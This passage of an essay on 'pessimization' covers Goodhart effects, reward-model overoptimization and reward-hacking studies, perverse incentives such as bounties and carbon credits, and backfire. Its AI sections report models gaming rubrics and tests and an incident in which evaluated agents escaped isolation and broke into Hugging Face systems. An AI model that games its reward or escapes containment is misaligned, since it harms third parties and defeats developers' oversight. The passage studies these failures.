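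Having some features at their minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. In the library, b can't go below zero, so the value can't go below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature the proxy leaves out must be able to get bad enough. Under those conditions, a robot with any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large amount. The robot's own work causes this reversal relative to the starting state.

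Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and variety are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Overall value rises at first and then falls below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern with every other pair of features as the proxy.

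They also found two ways to avoid the loss. One is for the robot to keep every unmentioned feature exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a full list of the features, and in a library with no spare hours the robot could change nothing. The other is for the designers to revise the proxy as they go, rewarding whichever features matter most at the moment. A library that started at two and eight could reward pages until the hours were even and then stop. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

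Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They think nobody can tell beforehand at what point further optimization will start to work against the true goal, because developers can't write down that goal and so can't specify the proxy's error. They conclude that there should be a limit on how hard developers optimize these systems.

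Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions, but they still treat the relative thickness of the tails as the main factor in the outcome. That seems wrong for reversals, because heavy tails alone only bring the goal back to the level of a random draw, and the 2025 example reversed faster with thinner tails. Their better argument is that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things out, and an optimizer will give up a lot of those things for a tiny gain in the proxy. This is the shared-budget mechanism, and it can produce a real reversal if nobody revises the proxy in time. Not knowing the turning point in advance is also less serious when people can check the goal directly, even if checking is expensive. A library can interview a few children every month and stop raising its target when they start reading less.

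### Which Goodhart effects are pessimization

A fall from a peak is over-optimization, but it counts as pessimization only if G ends below the stated baseline.

When the error is independent and the baseline is a random choice among the options, the regressional effect is therefore ordinary failure at worst. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise note that, in their own model, selecting for a high M gives you less G than M suggests, but more than you would have had without selecting.

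Extremal effects sometimes reverse the goal, but not always. In a simple version of Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal equals the proxy up to a value of 10, and beyond that it equals the proxy plus some number y. If y is −1, pushing the proxy from 10 to 12 raises the goal from 10 to 11. If y is −20, the same push lowers the goal to −8, which is a reversal relative to a baseline of zero.

Causal Goodhart effects often don't affect the goal. A teacher who changes the marks in the register makes them useless as a measure of learning, but the pupils know as much as before. Drilling exam technique may even help them a little. Drilling becomes pessimization if it takes up so much time that pupils learn less than they would have without it, which is another case of the proxy and the goal competing for a shared budget.

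In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, the damage depends on what the other party wants and can do. In the cobra story, for example, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Ending up with more cobras than before the reward would be a reversal, but it would come from how people respond to incentives, not from the statistics of the measure.

Even the independence result counts as a reversal if the baseline is doing nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a robot that moves at random with a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective. The random robot falls over and lies there. The superintelligent one might rearrange the whole world to suit an objective unrelated to what people want. On average, its result is no worse than an arbitrary arrangement of the world, but an arbitrary arrangement is far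 worse than the world people already have. The robot's competence makes this reversal possible. In the paper's model, the same flawed objective can produce valuable results if the designers limit the agent's abilities by the right amount.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish this from an agent that maximizes the negative of the true reward, which would typically do much worse still. Such an agent has no proxy that has diverged from the goal. The sign error at OpenAI was close to this second case, although the reward model there only imperfectly captured what people wanted.

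People can also bring about the opposite of their goal without using a faulty measure. The government whose sanctions provoked a war may have known throughout exactly how safe its citizens were.

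## Over-optimization in trained AI systems

Researchers who train a language model to optimize a proxy can track the true goal more closely than people can in a library or a valley. They can build a stand-in for human judgement, keep it out of the training, and measure the model against it as often as they like.

Their measurements use a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, and KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point. OpenAI also used both in 2019. KL divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

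### A stand-in for human judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its score stands for G. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models' scores stand for M.

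The researchers then optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means harder optimization. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the proxy.

One of the questions Gao and colleagues used was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a tornado, which scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model is flawed too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any damage caused by differences between the labels and what people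 really want.

Averaged over many questions, the scores followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The fitted gold scores are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

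### Two thresholds

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, exactly twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β, which is e (about 2.7) times as far out.

| Method | Peak at d = | Height of the peak | Back to the starting level at d = |
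|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the highest gold score, but it is the distance at which the highest score occurs.)

After the peak, further optimization makes the model worse, but the model is still better than the one the developers started with until the curve returns to zero. The result is a reversal relative to that starting model only once the curve drops below zero.

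It can take a great deal of optimization to bring the gold score back down to its starting level. In best-of-n sampling, this happens at twice the distance of the peak, which means four times the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, it happens at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, so if the gold score peaks at n = 100, it doesn't return to its starting level until n is about 5.2 million. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to raise the proxy score by the same amount, so its larger multiple doesn't make it safer.

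The largest best-of-n test, at n = 60,000, reached about 10 nats. The formula implies that the score could have fallen below zero there only if it had peaked by 2.5 nats, or about n = 32. Gao and colleagues describe gold scores that rise and later fall, but they don't state that any fell below the starting model's. They point out that their formulas imply an unlimited loss if optimization continues forever, but this is an extrapolation, and they warn that the curves may break down for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

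Developers can also move both thresholds. Suppose they retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons at regular intervals, dividing training into k equal stages. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), and the peak and the return to zero are both k times as far away. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but left those assumptions for others to test.

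Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data. The height grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This helps developers stop near the peak, but they can't use it to work out how far past the peak they could go before the model became worse than the one they started with.

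### Why "catastrophic Goodhart" is not a reversal

Despite its name, the "catastrophic Goodhart" theorem of Kwa and colleagues describes a model that ends up no more useful than it was before training.

Suppose the reward model's errors follow a power law, and the starting model has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of writing an answer that the reward model overrates by at least a million points. Training raises that chance to 1 in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The average reward rises by at least 100 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats, so a KL penalty hardly discourages the change. Picking the better of two answers, by comparison, produces a divergence of 0.19 nats. The other 9,999 answers in 10,000 are no better or worse than before. If the true value of an answer is never extreme, the average true value hardly changes, so the result is ordinary failure when measured against the starting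 model.

A reversal is possible if the true value can be extreme too. If each overrated answer is a million points worse than an ordinary one, the same 1-in-10,000 chance lowers the average of G by 100 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the same result, says that there is no guarantee about the true value when it has heavy tails, and that it "could even go to minus infinity", though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

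Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of such errors in the reward models they tested. They searched for text that one model would overrate, but producing the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. They think the declines that Gao and colleagues measured came instead from errors that depend on the true value, which can lower G even when huge errors are rare. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

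### Below the starting model

Reward hacking, as defined in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), is a reversal measured against a stated baseline. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some "base policy", such as ordinary human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. Deliberately maximizing the negative of the true reward doesn't count, because nobody would have thought that a reasonable proxy.

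One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars are meant to improve the flow among human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars imitated human drivers, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. When they were trained to maximize average speed, that correlation no longer held, and commutes were longer than with the imitating cars. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human preferences.

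This study is the best evidence that optimizing a proxy can reverse the goal in trained systems. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers used environments that others had already assembled to study reward hacking. They also found that training could beat the base policy if they penalized the system for reaching situations very different from those the base policy reached, so the same proxy could help or harm depending on how they used it.

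Most of the 2026 measurements give either a rate of cheating or a fall from a peak, and neither shows whether G ended below its starting level.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "well-organized" that a cheap AI judge checks. A model can meet that criterion by opening every answer with a tidy summary. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much scored the same answers. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. On medical questions, its score peaked at 31.2% and then declined while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in a judge couldn't make the scores diverge like this. However, the 21.5-point fall on science questions is measured from the peak,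 so it is a reversal only if the model scored above 46% before training.

Hiding a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced that fall to 16.4 points. Because any criterion could go unrewarded at a given step, a trick that satisfied only one criterion earned less reward on average.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in an AI judge, such as scoring answers higher when they praise themselves. Models that learned to exploit the bias did worse on benchmarks than models trained with a judge without the planted bias. This comparison shows the effect of the bias, but not whether the models became worse than they were before training, since a model could score below its counterpart and still have improved.

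The highest hacking rates come from *Countdown-Code* (2026). After preliminary training had primed them to cheat, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters started reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, reached 80–90% during training and finished above 96%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero despite the same priming. Some models began cheating once their honest performance stopped improving, while others stopped producing correct solutions they had produced earlier. The second pattern looks more like a reversal, since training took away something the models could do.

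*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models on images as well as text. During training, the reward for a 2-billion-parameter model rose steadily while its score from an independent judge fell, and the hacking rate reached 42.6%. The researchers asked whether the model had already been cheating before reinforcement learning, and concluded that the training selectively reinforced answers the independent judge rejected. This matters for the fourth condition in the working definition, because training would not have caused a weakness that already existed.

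A comparison in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows that the cheating rate alone reveals little about whether training served its goal. The researchers trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested them on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. On one benchmark, the models cheated 52% and 13% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary coding training. When the researchers repaired the contradictory tests to see how well the models could still code, performance had improved on that benchmark and worsened on another. If the goal was better code, the same training served it by one measure and reversed it by the other. The training did not pessimize the researchers' own goal, which was to study cheating.

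Coding agents already in use raise the same problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was larger for smaller models. A customer who expected a working kernel would be disappointed, but perhaps still better off than with no kernel.

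*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard problems, frontier coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. That may satisfy someone who only needs the answer, but it means that a test of whether the model can work it out has failed. Marklund and colleagues consider most published examples of reward hacking benign, and note that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective.

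### The July 2026 incident

A much less benign case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Such tests are meant to reveal dangerous abilities before anyone can misuse them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

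Nobody seems to have wanted the harm. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That rules out direct pessimization unless new evidence turns up. There is also no sign that OpenAI was working against its own aims, as the perverse form requires. The indirect form is the nearest match, because people who wanted safety set up capable agents with fewer restraints, and the agents used that freedom for another purpose. The match is imperfect because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

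An accident can still be pessimization, because the working definition doesn't require anyone to intend the harm. Whether this one was depends on whose goal one means. Hugging Face wanted its systems to be secure, but the breach came from someone else's accident and not from anything Hugging Face did in the name of that goal, so it wasn't pessimization of Hugging Face's goal. OpenAI ran the evaluation in the name of preventing harm from AI. If G is the absence of such harm in July, and the baseline is what would have happened without the evaluation, then the evaluation caused G to end lower, and the accident was pessimization of OpenAI's goal.

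Judging the evaluation against a different goal or at a later date could change the verdict. If the goal was to learn what the models could do, OpenAI learned a great deal, though not in the way it had planned. If the safeguards it has added since then prevent a worse attack next year, the evaluation may turn out to have reduced harm overall, but nobody can check that yet.

Events before the breach bear on whether it was merely bad luck. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's findings that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach and that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The evidence for those earlier months comes mainly from OpenAI. The research organizations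 METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The warnings make it harder to treat the breach as a freak event. Suppose such an evaluation prevents one unit of harm on average, and an escape causes 50. Running it is then an expected reversal if the chance of an escape is above 2%. Agents had already been breaking out of their test environments, which is a good reason to raise one's estimate of that chance. If it was above the break-even point by July, continuing without stronger controls was a mistake even before anything reached Hugging Face. Estimating the chance for such evaluations in general would require counting all of them, including the many that presumably ended without anyone outside the company noticing.

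## Perverse incentives

A perverse incentive is a reward that makes it profitable to worsen the problem its designers meant to reduce. Suppose a town council pays schools £50 for every child who hardly reads in spring but reads regularly by autumn. A school can earn the money by helping children find books they like. It can also discourage children from reading before the spring count, so that more of them qualify. The incentive is perverse even if every head teacher is too honest to do this.

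A perverse incentive only does damage if people respond to it, whereas Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody is seeking a reward. The clerk who added ten hours to some of the library's totals accidentally led the librarians to choose the wrong schemes. A perverse incentive can also do damage without a faulty measure. If a school puts children off books in February, the spring and autumn counts can both be accurate.

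Pessimization is an outcome, and a perverse incentive is one possible cause of it. The council's payments might still raise reading overall if most schools earn them honestly. The library's prizes could reduce reading without creating a perverse incentive, since no child gained anything by reading less.

### The cobra story

In the best-known example, the British rulers of India offer a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. The officials find out and cancel the bounty. The breeders release their now worthless snakes, and there are more cobras than before.

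Ngo notes that people often use this story to illustrate Goodhart's law, but stresses the rise in cobras. Goodhart's law explains only why the count of dead cobras stopped being a reliable guide to how many were left in the wild. This would have happened even if the breeders had killed all their snakes at the end, but the policy achieved the opposite of its goal only because they released them.

Ngo also calls the story apocryphal, and the historical record supports him. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue organization Friends of Snakes Society, traces the story through old newspapers and government files. The name "cobra effect" dates from 2001, when the German economist Horst Siebert used it, but the rumour about cobra breeding is much older.

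In 1872 the province of Madras began paying two annas, or threepence, for each venomous snake. That March, people collected rewards for 74 snakes. A year later the monthly figure was 425,057, and the government had spent £15,728 in twelve months. In May 1873 it halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper article that September mentioned an allegation that some people were breeding cobras for the money. Its author gave a reason to doubt this: so much of the province was wild scrub that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited.

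In 1877 the government of Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage people to breed snakes, but it cited no cases. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary replied that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, in case the young were venomous and earned a reward. Those snakes would mostly have hatched anyway, so paying for them still reduced the number in the wild. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who supported bounties, wrote that venomous snakes took too long to grow for breeding them to pay.

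Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Missing records can't prove that nobody bred snakes for the rewards, and the organization wants people to stop using the term, which it considers a slur on Indians. The belief lasted into the twentieth century. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 15 April 1907 vol 172 c584* (1907), part of the official record of the British Parliament, an MP told the Secretary of State for India that the rewards encouraged snake charmers to breed snakes. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, and replied that all of India usually spent no more than £200 a year on the rewards.

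A trial in Bangalore in 1873 suggests that a bounty can also fail by wasting money without making the problem worse. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes how Edward Nicholson, the doctor in charge, paid eight annas a cobra, and villagers were soon bringing him as many as 20 at a time. When he cut the rate to three annas, they brought far fewer. He concluded that a low reward would make no noticeable difference to the number of cobras, while a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them. He thought the government could then spend without limit and cobras would still be "nearly as plentiful as ever in Bangalore".

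### The rats of Hanoi

There is better evidence for a bounty on rats in French-ruled Hanoi in 1902. The historian Michael Vann published an article about it in 2003. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that he came across it by chance in the French colonial archives, in a file labelled "Destruction of Animals in the City". He hadn't heard of perverse incentives until the producers of *Freakonomics* phoned him in 2012.

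Plague was spreading from southern China, and researchers had recently found that rat fleas carried it. Rats were thriving in Hanoi's new sewers. When the sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike, the city offered the public a few cents for each rat's tail. The records begin in April with a few hundred dead rats a day. The daily count soon reached the thousands, peaked at more than 20,000, and had dropped to zero by the end of the July records.

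In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann explains that the city asked for tails because officials didn't want thousands of dead rats at city hall. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and freeing the rats to breed. The authorities also found rat farms in villages outside the city, and smugglers who brought in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

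The bounty clearly created a perverse incentive that people acted on, but Hanoi may not have ended up with more rats than it would have had without the bounty. The daily figures are for rats reported dead, and some of those rats were still alive without their tails. Nobody seems to have counted the living rats, so the bounty could have reduced their number a little, had no effect, or increased it.

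### When a bounty leaves more snakes

Suppose a district has 10,000 wild snakes, and that number would stay the same without a bounty. The government offers ten coins for each dead snake, and hunters kill 4,000 wild ones. Farmers also breed snakes, and have 7,000 in cages when the government finds out.

While the scheme runs, there are 6,000 snakes in the wild. The government is paying for farmed snakes as well as wild ones, but the public is safer than before. Then the government cancels the bounty and the farmers release their 7,000 snakes. There are now 13,000 wild snakes, which is 3,000 more than there would have been without the scheme.

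In general, let N be the number of wild snakes without the bounty, K the number of wild snakes that hunters kill because of it, B the number in cages at the end, and s the share of those that reach the wild and survive. The number of wild snakes afterwards is

N − K + sB

This is higher than N if sB is greater than K. With 4,000 wild snakes dead and 7,000 in cages, the scheme makes things worse if more than about 57% of the farmed snakes survive in the wild. If half survive, the district has 9,500 snakes, and the bounty has still helped slightly.

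For B to be above zero, breeding a snake has to cost less than the bounty. The cost includes food, the farmer's time and the risks of being bitten or caught. If breeding costs six coins a snake, farmers make a profit of four coins on each one. If it costs twelve, nobody breeds snakes, and the bounty can't produce a reversal in this way. But the bounty also has to be higher than the cost of catching a wild snake, or nobody will hunt. A safe bounty therefore lies between the cost of catching and the cost of breeding, if catching costs less.

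This helps explain why the Hanoi story is more believable than the cobra story. If Fayrer was right, breeding a cobra cost more than the government was likely to pay for one, and catching a wild one was much cheaper. Rats, by contrast, breed quickly and live on scraps. Because the city accepted tails, people could also collect the reward without killing the rat, which could then return to the sewers while the scheme was still running.

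Nicholson's imported cobras could have caused a local reversal too. If dealers had held thousands of cobras from distant villages when the bounty ended and released them in Bangalore, the city would have had more cobras, although India as a whole would not.

The farmed snakes reach the wild only if somebody releases them or lets them escape. In the example, the government triggers the release by cancelling the scheme. It could instead pay the bounty one last time for all 7,000 caged snakes, which would cost 70,000 coins and leave 6,000 in the wild. The offer would need to be sudden and brief, or farmers would breed more snakes to sell. Even if the snakes are released, the reversal might be temporary. If the land can feed only 10,000 snakes, the extra 3,000 will eventually starve.

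### Credits for destroying waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Joint Implementation, a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let factories in developed countries earn credits by destroying such gases. Each credit lets its buyer emit the equivalent of one tonne of carbon dioxide.

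In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared how much waste gas two Russian plants produced before and after they could earn credits, and checked whether output of useful products had grown to match. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste rose dramatically after crediting began in 2008, with no corresponding rise in useful output. One of the plants also made sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. Before it could earn credits, it produced two tonnes of waste SF₆ for every 100 tonnes it could sell. Between 2008 and 2010 it produced 16.9 tonnes per 100, about 88% of which it would not have produced at the old rate.

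The profits were large enough to explain this. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), the credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas, and in some cases more than the cost of making the main product. This is like a bounty on pests that covers the cost of breeding them. International supervisors could have caught the abuse, but the host country decided whether to involve them, and the projects they oversaw produced only 3% of the scheme's credits.

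The plants earned their credits by destroying the extra gas, so most of it never reached the atmosphere. The damage came from the credits, which let their buyers emit more. Suppose a plant would normally release waste equivalent to ten tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it destroys that waste and sells ten credits, the buyer emits ten tonnes more and total emissions don't change. Now suppose the plant deliberately makes another 25 tonnes' worth, destroys all 35 and sells 35 credits. It has prevented only ten tonnes of emissions, but the buyers emit 35 tonnes more, so total emissions rise by 25 tonnes.

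Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 million and 33 million extra credits. If the buyers used them all instead of cutting their own emissions, the world emitted up to 33 million tonnes more than it would have if these projects had earned no credits. That is the reverse of the policy's intended effect, not just a smaller reduction than its designers hoped for.

The true figure could be lower for two reasons. Some buyers may have had more permits than they needed, which would fit the fall in the price of a credit from over €20 in 2008 to less than €1. Schneider also points out that a country with an ambitious target would have to make up for worthless credits with cuts elsewhere. Still, it would take a lot of unused credits or compensating cuts to bring the increase to zero. The finding applies to these projects and doesn't show that carbon markets in general have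 increased emissions.

One remedy is to stop paying for unusually high levels of waste. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) had already suggested this for a similar scheme in developing countries, where the crediting rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant the factories made. If a plant can earn credits only for the first two tonnes of waste per 100 tonnes of product, it has no reason to make 16.9 tonnes. The problem may return, though, because a briefing by an environmental campaign group (EIA, 2024) warns of perverse incentives in newer proposals to award carbon credits for destroying such gases.

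### Cutting down the forest before the woodpecker arrives

A law can create a perverse incentive without paying anybody, if people can avoid a cost by doing damage. The United States' Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it illegal to kill an endangered animal, and regulators and courts extended the ban to damaging its habitat. Landowners could still cut down a forest that had no endangered animals.

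The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines and may travel 15 miles to find new ones. If a colony settled on someone's land, the rules of the late 1980s could cost the owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, worked out when an owner would do better by cutting early. In simplified notation, the condition is

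q(D − A) > C

where q is the chance that woodpeckers arrive and the government finds them, D is what the timber would earn, A is what the land could earn under the restrictions, and C is the cost of cutting before the trees are ready. If the timber is worth $100,000, the restricted land $20,000, and cutting early costs $10,000, the owner should cut once q is above one in eight.

They tested this on 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, which government surveyors had visited in the mid-1980s and again about five years later. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot and allowed for the age and value of the trees, site quality and type of owner. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being felled if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were many. The results were similar within ten miles. Within five miles, the effect was smaller and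 could have been due to chance, perhaps because the law already protected some of those plots.

Lueck and Michael estimate that owners felled between about 5,000 and 15,000 acres of mature pine to avoid the rules, enough to house 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies under ideal conditions. So the law did some harm to the species it protected, but the woodpeckers may still have been better off with it, because it also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting their forest. Nobody knows how much of that forest they would have felled without the law.

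In the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, private land had 84 colonies in the early 1980s, and early cutting removed enough habitat for another 21 to 67. If we count actual and potential colonies equally, the law did more good than harm if it saved more than 67 of the 84, and more harm than good if it saved fewer than 21. Between those numbers, the answer depends on how much habitat was lost. Lueck and Michael suspect that the law did little to increase habitat on private land in those years, but they say they can't calculate its net effect. Early cutting therefore made the law less effective, and may or may not have made it a reversal.

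The incentive weakened when the government relaxed the rules. In 1992 it roughly halved the area of old pine that owners had to protect for each colony, and from 1995 it promised owners who looked after their existing woodpeckers that they wouldn't face further restrictions if more arrived. In the draft *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. They also found that logging in national forests in the Pacific Northwest fell when the law protected the spotted owl. Managers of public forests don't own the timber, so they had no comparable reason to cut it early.

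The woodpecker has since recovered somewhat. News From The States reports about 7,800 clusters of birds in 2020, two to five times as many as in the 1960s. But most colonies are on public land, so the increase is little evidence of how the rules affected private owners. The US Department of the Interior has announced that it will no longer count habitat destruction as harm to a species. That would remove most of owners' reason to cut trees early, but also the rule that stops them from felling trees the birds already live in.

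### Waste, weaker results and reversal

A perverse incentive merely wastes money if people collect the reward without affecting the outcome it was meant to improve. For example, farmers who breed snakes for a bounty and kill every one of them cost the government money but leave the wild population unchanged.

If people's responses to a scheme damage its goal, that damage has to be weighed against the good the scheme does. A bounty that removes 4,000 wild snakes and adds 3,000 has lost three-quarters of its benefit, but it still leaves 1,000 fewer wild snakes than there would be without it. It becomes pessimization when it adds more than 4,000. Ngo classes the cobra story as the indirect form because the breeders want money and don't particularly want more cobras in the wild. A group that depends on a problem for its income may also have a perverse incentive, but in that case the people working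 against the goal are the ones who say they support it.

A scheme with a large benefit can therefore do good overall despite a good deal of abuse, but carbon credits have no spare benefit to offset abuse. Even an honest credit leaves total emissions unchanged, because the buyer emits what the seller saves, so every false credit that someone uses raises the total.

A law announced long before it takes effect has the same weakness in the meantime. In early 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount in a few months, according to Lueck and Michael. The proposed rules weren't yet protecting any wetlands, so at that point the proposal had only done harm. Whether it was a reversal in the long run depends on how much wetland the rules later saved.

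## Backfire and unintended consequences

Snake farmers and owners of waste-gas plants undermine a policy's goal because they make money by doing so. A plan can also bring about the opposite of its goal when nobody gains from it, and people then usually say the plan backfired. Several fields use the term "backfire", each with its own goal and baseline.

| Field | Goal | Baseline | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
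| Persuasion research | Less belief in a false claim | Belief without the correction | Belief in the claim rises |
| Energy economics | Lower energy use | Use without the efficiency improvement | Use rises |
| Programme evaluation | Better outcomes for participants | A similar group that didn't take part | Participants end up worse off |
| AI safety | Less danger from AI | What would happen without the intervention | The danger grows |

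In the first three fields, researchers can often compare people who received the treatment with people who didn't. In discussions of AI safety, "backfire risk" is usually a forecast that nobody can check yet, as in the remarks DiGiovanni collected.

Ngo mentions backfiring as an everyday way of talking about pessimization, but distinguishing them is useful. Backfire is the result of a single action, while pessimization is the tendency of a sustained effort to bring about the opposite of its goal. Suppose the library prints a poster so patronizing that children who see it read five minutes less a week. The poster has backfired, but the scheme as a whole has still worked if the rest of it adds half an hour.

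A scheme can also pessimize its goal when no single part of it appears to backfire. Each prize might increase reading in the week when the library awards it, so the weekly figures would show no backfire. But after ten weeks the children might expect payment and read less than they would have without the scheme.

A single backfire, however well documented, is weak evidence of a tendency. Persuasion research is a good place to look for such a tendency because many researchers have tried to produce the same backfire.

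### Corrections that strengthen a false belief

The best-known experiments are in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war in words that might suggest Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students read a version that also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles or active weapons programme just before the invasion. All the students then rated how far they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them before American troops arrived.

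Among students who weren't conservatives, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Among conservatives, it was 32% without the correction and 64% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who read an unwelcome fact may look for arguments against it, and that if they search hard, they can end up with more support for their old view than they started with. They doubted that distrust of the media alone could explain the result, because ignoring a distrusted correction wouldn't make the false belief stronger.

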